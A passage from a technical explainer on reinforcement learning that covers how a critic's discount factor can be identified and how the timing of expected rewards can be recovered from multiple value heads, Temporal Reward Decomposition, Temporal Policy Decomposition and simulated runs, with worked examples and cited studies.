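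People's choices may not determine a single discount. In a numerical example with three states and two options, discounts of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the choices exactly. A small response to the future can mean that people care little about it, or that they care a lot but the options lead to similar futures. Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, only finitely many discounts fit once values very close to 1 are ruled out. Some problems, such as deciding when to stop, have a unique answer. A critic makes the task easier because it gives the values directly, and the equal-reward formula then has only one solution.

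More recently, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, replaced exact equalities with weaker assumptions about the shape of the payoffs. They applied the method to crop choices in an Iowa county from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, they bounded the yearly discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, assuming only that payoffs rise with market profitability. Most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99.

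### Discounts from an agent's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its actions. Many of its methods take the discount as given, but Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat both the rewards and the discount as unknown. For each candidate discount γ′, they describe all the rewards that would make the observed policy optimal. These rewards equal V(s) minus γ′ times the average next value, for any V, with an optional penalty on actions the agent never takes. The same formula applies to a critic with unknown rewards, except that here V is unknown too.

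Xu and colleagues choose the discount by testing how well the inferred policy predicts held-out actions. With few demonstrations, a discount below the true one often works better because it limits overfitting. Their method therefore finds a useful discount, which need not be the one the demonstrator used.

Several agents with the same rewards but different discounts provide more information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent's policy keeps some randomness, its behaviour under two known discounts can determine the rewards up to a constant.

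Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, asked what happens when the discounts are unknown. They searched over combinations of discounts in steps of 0.01 in three small environments, using exact policies. With three agents, only the true combination had rewards that reproduced all three policies. They tried two agents in one environment, where every pair of discounts had rewards that reproduced both policies, and about 40% of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks. In the same environment, one of their learning algorithms estimated discounts of roughly 0, 0.35 and 1 for three agents, which put the agents in the right order but didn't match the true values.

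Two value outputs can be enough where two policies are not. If both outputs predict the same unknown reward under the same policy, then in every state

V₁(s) − γ₁V₁(s′) = V₂(s) − γ₂V₂(s′)

Each state adds an equation, and only the two discounts are unknown. For the loop's values at γ = 0.8 and 0.9, two of the three states are enough to recover both discounts. The method fails if one set of next-state values is a multiple of the other, which happens when every step gives the same reward. It can also fail if each output estimates values for the policy that is best under its own discount, as in some of the Atari agents with several discounts.

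These results assume a fixed discount for each agent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier research into which rewards can be identified made the same assumption.

### Tests on deep critics

Literature searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that recovers an undocumented γ from a deep critic. The evidence for the slope and growth tests is therefore algebra and small examples, which don't show how large the errors would be in a real network.

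The Crafter study by Naderi and colleagues has the materials closest to those needed to recover the discount from a trained critic, but it takes γ = 0.99 as given and tests whether the critic ranks altered states correctly. In 95.61% of comparisons, for example, the critic gave the highest value to a state with both a diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to collect it. A ranking like this would probably be much the same at γ = 0.98, so it is weak evidence about the discount.

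But their 10,000 episodes contain about 9.4 million transitions, and the game's reward rules are known. A researcher could run the slope test on these transitions, leaving out the steps that end in lava, and compare the result with 0.99. Repeating this with critics trained at several hidden discounts would show how far apart two discounts must be for the test to distinguish them.

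## Whether several discounts reveal when reward is expected

Even if the interpreter knows γ, a single output doesn't show when the rewards will arrive. A critic with several value outputs, or heads, gives more to work with, because each head adds up the same future rewards with different weights. Call the list of rewards expected at each future step the reward schedule, and write ρₜ for the expected reward t steps ahead. The head with discount γ then outputs

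V(γ) = ρ₀ + γρ₁ + γ²ρ₂ + γ³ρ₃ + …

Each head gives one equation in the same unknowns, ρ₀, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. If a run lasts at most T steps, exact outputs at T different discounts determine the whole schedule, just as two points determine a line and three a parabola. Writing γ as e^(−s) turns the sum into a discrete Laplace transform, which describes a signal by its totals under many rates of exponential decay, so recovering the schedule means inverting that transform.

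### One reward, two heads

Suppose the agent expects a single reward of 10 points in 20 steps. The head with γ = 0.9 outputs 10 × 0.9²⁰ = 1.216, and the head with γ = 0.99 outputs 10 × 0.99²⁰ = 8.179. An interpreter who knows that only one reward is coming can recover both its delay d and its size. Dividing one output by the other cancels the size:

(0.99/0.9)ᵈ = 8.179/1.216 = 6.73

so d = ln 6.73 / ln 1.1 = 20. The size is then 8.179/0.99²⁰, or 10.

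Without that knowledge, two outputs aren't enough. A schedule with 3.15 points at step 10 and 7.97 points at step 40 gives the same values at both discounts:

| Schedule | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at step 20 | 1.22 | 3.58 | 8.18 |
| 3.15 at step 10, 7.97 at step 40 | 1.22 | 2.91 | 8.18 |
| 5 at step 18, 5 at step 22 | 1.24 | 3.60 | 8.18 |

A third head at γ = 0.95 separates the first two rows. If no reward can be negative, exact outputs at three discounts rule out every alternative to a single reward. Subtracting the single reward from any other schedule gives differences that are negative only at step 20, so their sign changes at most twice from the first step to the last. By Descartes' rule of signs, the two schedules can have equal values at no more than two discounts.

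The third row shows why exact outputs matter. Splitting the reward between steps 18 and 22 raises the outputs by 2.2%, 0.5% and 0.02%. A critic with errors of 3% can't distinguish this schedule from the single reward.

### Why more discounts help slowly

Heads with similar discounts give nearly the same equation, so the estimated delay is more sensitive to errors in their outputs. With a single reward, a 1% error in one output shifts the estimate by about 0.1 steps for discounts of 0.9 and 0.99, one step for 0.98 and 0.99, and ten steps for 0.990 and 0.991.

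The errors grow much faster when the interpreter tries to recover more of the schedule. In the earlier example, a reward of 10 arrives at step 20, but suppose the interpreter knows only that rewards can arrive every ten steps. With three possible times, there are three heads, with discounts of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. With five possible times, there are two more heads, at 0.97 and 0.98. In both cases, the 0.95 head's estimate is 1% too high and the others are exact.

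| Step | True reward | Recovered with three heads | Recovered with five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.2 | −4.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 11.0 | 42.2 |
| 30 | 0 | −0.8 | −74.1 |
| 40 | 0 | (not estimated) | 72.6 |
| 50 | 0 | (not estimated) | −25.9 |

To isolate the reward at step 40, the interpreter needs a weighted sum of the five discount curves that equals 1 at step 40 and 0 at the other four times. Fedus and colleagues also combine exponential curves to build a hyperbolic one, but a hyperbolic curve is smooth and their weights can all be positive. A spike at one step requires large weights of opposite sign. Here the weight on the 0.95 head is about 2,000, so an error of 0.036 in its output becomes an error of 73 in the reward estimate.

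Knowing that rewards can't be negative would rule out the last column. Adding heads also helps if the number of possible times stays at five, because their errors partly cancel. But cutting random error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many heads even if their errors are independent, and heads on a shared network tend to make similar errors.

The timing also gets blurrier with distance. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, invert a Laplace transform to give an agent a memory of past inputs. Their method uses Post's inversion formula, which takes the k-th derivative of the transform with respect to s. Applied to future rewards, this weights a reward t steps ahead in proportion to

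tᵏe^(−st)

which peaks at t = k/s. The spread of this window, measured as its standard deviation divided by its mean, is 1/√(k+1) at every delay. With k = 8 it is a third, so a window with a mean delay of 20 steps has a standard deviation of about 7 steps, and one with a mean of 200 steps has a standard deviation of 67. Reducing the spread to a tenth would take k = 99, and a 99th derivative estimated from the differences between heads would magnify any error enormously.

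### All the heads must evaluate the same policy

As with hyperbolic averaging, solving for the schedule requires every head to evaluate the same policy, which heads trained by Q-learning may not do.

Suppose an agent can take 10 points in 5 steps or 30 points in 40 steps, but not both. At γ = 0.9, the 10 points are worth more, so the head with that discount has a value of 5.90. At γ = 0.99, the 30 points are worth more, so the head with that discount has a value of 20.07. Applying the single-reward formula to these two values gives a reward of 23 points in 13 steps, which neither choice offers. Both values are correct, and the error comes entirely from combining them.

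The state-value heads of an actor-critic agent don't have this problem if they all learn from the actor's behaviour. A designer can also avoid it in Q-learning by using the same next action in every head's target, for example the one the agent would take.

### What two heads do show

Two heads can still give a rough idea of timing. Subtracting the output at γ = 0.9 from the output at γ = 0.99 leaves a sum in which a reward t steps ahead has weight 0.99ᵗ − 0.9ᵗ. An immediate reward has no weight. The weight is 0.09 at one step, peaks at 0.71 around step 25, and falls to 0.37 at step 100 and 0.05 at step 300. The difference therefore measures reward in a broad middle range. It can be zero even when large rewards and losses are expected soon. For example, a gain of 10 points at step 5 and a loss of 5.1 points at step 25 almost cancel.

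The ratio is more informative when rewards can't be negative. A reward t steps ahead contributes 1.1ᵗ times as much to the second output as to the first. So if the ratio is 6.73, which is 1.1²⁰, the critic's values imply some reward at step 20 or later and some at step 20 or earlier.

When there are several rewards, the single-reward formula gives an average of the mean delays at all discounts between those of the two heads. Each mean delay weights the rewards by their discounted size. For the schedule with rewards at steps 10 and 40, the mean delay is 12.9 steps at γ = 0.9 and 29.6 steps at γ = 0.99. The formula gives a delay between these, 20 steps, although no reward arrives at step 20.

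Two heads can also help compare actions. If both heads assume the same policy afterwards, and one action has the higher value at γ = 0.9 while another has the higher value at γ = 0.99, then each action must lead to more reward than the other at some step, which a single head can't show.

### Dopamine neurons with different discounts

Neuroscientists often describe the activity of dopamine neurons as a TD error, the difference between a reward prediction and its updated target. Several studies suggest that these neurons don't all use the same discount.

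In a 2025 study, a team including Masset and Pablo Tano recorded neurons in mice during two behavioural tasks. According to Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department, some neurons responded mainly to immediate outcomes while others tracked reward over much longer periods. Masset said this variation was previously thought to be noise. The team also used artificial networks to test the computational advantages of learning at several timescales.

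Other recordings link the discount to location in the brain. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* reports two example neurons from monkeys. A discount of 0.66, or an effective horizon of about three task steps, best fitted the neuron deep in the ventromedial part of the midbrain. A discount of 0 best fitted the other neuron, which was nearer the surface in the dorsolateral part, so only the immediate reward mattered. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* measured dopamine release in three parts of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals. Discounting became steeper from the ventral part to the dorsomedial and then the dorsolateral part.

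Neurons with different discounts could support hyperbolic choices without any part of the brain working out when reward will arrive. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled an agent as many small units with different exponential discounts. Together, the units made the agent discount hyperbolically, and the model's prediction errors matched dopamine recordings from standard conditioning experiments.

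Margarida Sousa and colleagues make the stronger claim that dopamine neurons represent when reward is expected. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where they did the work, reports that a varied population of these neurons encodes a map of possible rewards across time and magnitude. Such a map would contain more information than a set of ordinary value heads, which average over possible magnitudes.

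Decoding a delay from neurons can be much easier than inverting a critic. If an experiment uses one reward size and only a few delays, the decoder only has to tell those delays apart. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 points is worth 5.9 at a delay of 5 steps, 3.5 at 10, 1.2 at 20 and 0.15 at 40, so the output of even a single noisy head could be enough to distinguish them. Success on such a task wouldn't mean that the same neurons could reveal an unknown schedule with several rewards.

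### One output per future step

A designer can avoid the inversion by training the network to predict the schedule directly. Towers and colleagues call their version Temporal Reward Decomposition. The critic has one output for each of the next N discounted expected rewards and a final output, called the tail, for everything after that. For the drone going down to the coins, the outputs are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81.

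Towers and colleagues found in their experiments that training only the sum of the outputs towards the usual TD target doesn't work. The sum is the same whether the network puts 5 points in the first output or the fourth, so the target doesn't favour the right one. Their loss instead gives each output its own target. The first output's target is the reward the agent has just received. For each later output except the tail, the target is γ times the output one place earlier in the next state, because a reward three steps from the next state is four steps from this one. The tail's target is γ times the sum of the tail and the last separate output in the next state.

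Suppose γ is 0.9, there are three separate outputs and a tail, and the next state's outputs are 0, 0.9, 0.81 and 5. If the agent has just received 1 point, the targets for the current state are

1, 0, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.9 × (0.81 + 5) = 5.229

The targets add up to 7.039, which is also the ordinary TD target, 1 + 0.9 × 6.71. They all use the same next action, the one with the highest total, so every output evaluates the same policy.

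Towers and colleagues retrained existing DQN agents on Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The new network first learned from the old agent's stored experience for a million steps, then played for 4 million steps. An extra loss kept its choices close to the old agent's. They ran each setting three times, and the number of outputs had no significant effect on the final score. The published scores for one run with 25 separate outputs are:

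| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Retraining took about seven hours on one graphics processor and ran at 248 steps per second, compared with 274 for ordinary DQN. Part of the slowdown comes from running the old agent alongside the new one.

The explanations used 40 separate outputs. In one Space Invaders position, the network predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps. Its predictions were confident for the rewards 6 and 15 steps away, but the prediction for the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. In a Breakout position, it predicted rewards about 15 steps apart. Because the agents trained on clipped rewards, which are 0 or 1 in these games, each expected reward is also the probability of scoring at that step. But the expected rewards don't show how these probabilities are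 related. A probability of 0.5 at each of steps 10 and 20 could mean one certain reward that arrives at either step, or two independent chances of a reward.

Comparing schedules can also explain a small difference between two actions. In a Seaquest position, firing brought a reward slightly sooner than doing nothing. The two schedules then converged, probably because the agent would fire a moment later anyway.

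The separate outputs also let researchers see which parts of the screen matter for near and distant rewards. Towers and colleagues used GradCAM, a method that measures how strongly the features in a chosen layer affect a chosen output. In a Breakout position, the ball mattered most for the reward one step away, while the bricks mattered more than the ball for the reward 40 steps away. An ordinary critic has only one output to analyse, so GradCAM would combine the features that matter for near rewards with those that matter for distant ones.

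Forty steps is a short window for an agent with γ = 0.99. If reward arrives at a constant rate, the 40 outputs hold only 33% of the value and the tail holds the rest. Covering 95% would take 299 outputs. Alternatively, 30 outputs could cover 300 steps in groups of ten, but they would show only which ten-step block a reward falls in.

The evidence that the predicted reward schedules are right is weaker than the evidence that the agents play well. Towers and colleagues compare the sum of the outputs with the original agent's Q-values and find them close, but different schedules can have the same sum. Their evidence for the timing is that it matches how often the agent can shoot an alien or hit a brick. Comparing each predicted reward with the rewards that follow over many episodes would test the timing directly.

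### Subtracting fixed horizons

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the agent unchanged and train a separate predictor for its policy. The predictor learns Qₕ, the expected return over the next h steps only, for every h up to a limit H. Its target is

r + γQₕ₋₁(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action the agent's policy would choose in the next state, and Q₀ is 0. Subtracting neighbouring horizons isolates one reward. For example, Q₂₁ − Q₂₀ is the expected reward 20 steps ahead multiplied by γ²⁰.

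These equations are much easier to solve than those from several discounts, because each reward needs only one subtraction and one division. Since the horizon is finite, γ can be 1, which removes the division. In that case, if Q₂₀ and Q₂₁ are each wrong by at most 0.1, the calculated reward is wrong by at most 0.2. At γ = 0.9 the limit would be about 1.6, because dividing by 0.9²⁰ magnifies the error.

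Temporal Reward Decomposition learns each future reward directly, and it works with data from other policies when each output covers one step. Ruggeri and colleagues argue, however, that learning these rewards directly would require data collected under the policy itself, so they learn the value for each horizon first. Subtracting the target for one horizon from the target for the next cancels r and leaves γ times the previous difference in the next state, which is the update Temporal Reward Decomposition uses. With a table instead of a neural network, and the same learning rate throughout, the two methods would learn identical reward schedules for a given policy.

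The predictor can also learn the probability of an event at each future step. Ruggeri and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off before running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. The reward is 10 points for a pickup, 20 for a drop-off, −1 for each move, and −100 for running out of fuel.

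With 10 units of fuel, the predictor put the pickup at steps 4 to 5 and the drop-off at around steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it predicted that the taxi would refuel first, pick up the passenger at step 18 or later and finish at steps 23 to 29. A single value would differ between the two states, but it wouldn't show the detour to the gas station.

Event probabilities can also reveal events whose rewards cancel out in an expected reward. If a step has a 25% chance of a drop-off and a 5% chance of running out of fuel, the expected reward from the two events is 20 × 0.25 − 100 × 0.05 = 0, so the reward schedule would be the same if neither could happen.

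The researchers compared the predictions with exact probabilities, using the states the taxi visited in 10,000 episodes. The mean squared errors were all below 0.0006, but the largest errors were substantial:

| Event | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
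| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

These are averages over ten training runs. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, but the average errors support this better than the largest errors do. Many events have a probability close to 0 during most steps, so a predictor can have a small average error and still give a misleading explanation in a particular state. The risk is greater for comparisons with actions the agent didn't choose, because the largest errors are usually higher there.

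Most errors in the taxi experiment were underestimates. The predictions start at 0 and the predictor learns each horizon from the one before it, so it learns distant events last. A low predicted probability for a distant event may therefore mean the predictor needs more training.

### Simulated runs and the cost of each method

If a simulator is available, the interpreter can run the agent from the current state many times and average the reward at each step across runs. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use simulated future trajectories to explain an agent that controls water levels in four connected tanks. They chose this approach because it doesn't require retraining the agent.

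One run isn't enough when outcomes are random. In the taxi world, the most likely outcome of ten moves is meeting no traffic, but this happens in only 35% of runs. With 1,000 runs, an estimated probability of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

| Method | What it needs | Timing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting several value heads | Accurate heads with known discounts and one policy | A rough average, or a few well-separated rewards |
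| Temporal Reward Decomposition | A retrained critic with N + 1 outputs per action | Each step up to N, then one total |
| Temporal Policy Decomposition | A separate predictor for each type of outcome, with H outputs per action | Each step up to H |
| Simulated runs | A simulator and many runs per state | Each step, as far as the simulator runs |

Inverting value estimates from several discounts to recover the timing of reward takes little extra work only if the model already has a head for each discount. A designer who would have to add those heads would get more detail about timing by using the same number of outputs to predict reward at separate steps or horizons.

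### Whether a retrained network explains the original agent

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes policies that people can interpret directly from surrogate models, which imitate an agent that is hard to interpret. A network retrained with Temporal Reward Decomposition can be either. It chooses actions by adding up its outputs, so the schedule of expected rewards is part of how the new agent decides. The same network is a surrogate when it is used to explain the original agent.

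The more closely the two agents agree, the better the new agent's schedule of expected rewards represents the old one's. An extra loss in retraining pulls the new agent towards the old one's choices, but the weight of this loss falls as the new agent's score rises relative to the old one's. In the published run, the retrained agent scored 3% higher on Breakout, 9% higher on Space Invaders and 13% higher on Ms. Pac-Man. Some of this may be chance, but if the new agent plays differently, its schedule includes rewards the old one wouldn't collect. Comparing the two agents' actions in the same states would be a better check than comparing their scores.

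Temporal Policy Decomposition avoids this problem by keeping the original policy fixed. An accurate predictor then gives the rewards that policy will collect, but these aren't necessarily the rewards the original critic predicts. Suppose the critic outputs 12 for some state, and the predictor's rewards, discounted in the same way, add up to 10. The critic's estimate is 2 too high, but the predictor's rewards don't show which steps the error comes from. Simulated runs have the same limitation. In all three methods, the timing comes from new training or new runs, and the original critic's output can only be used to check the total.
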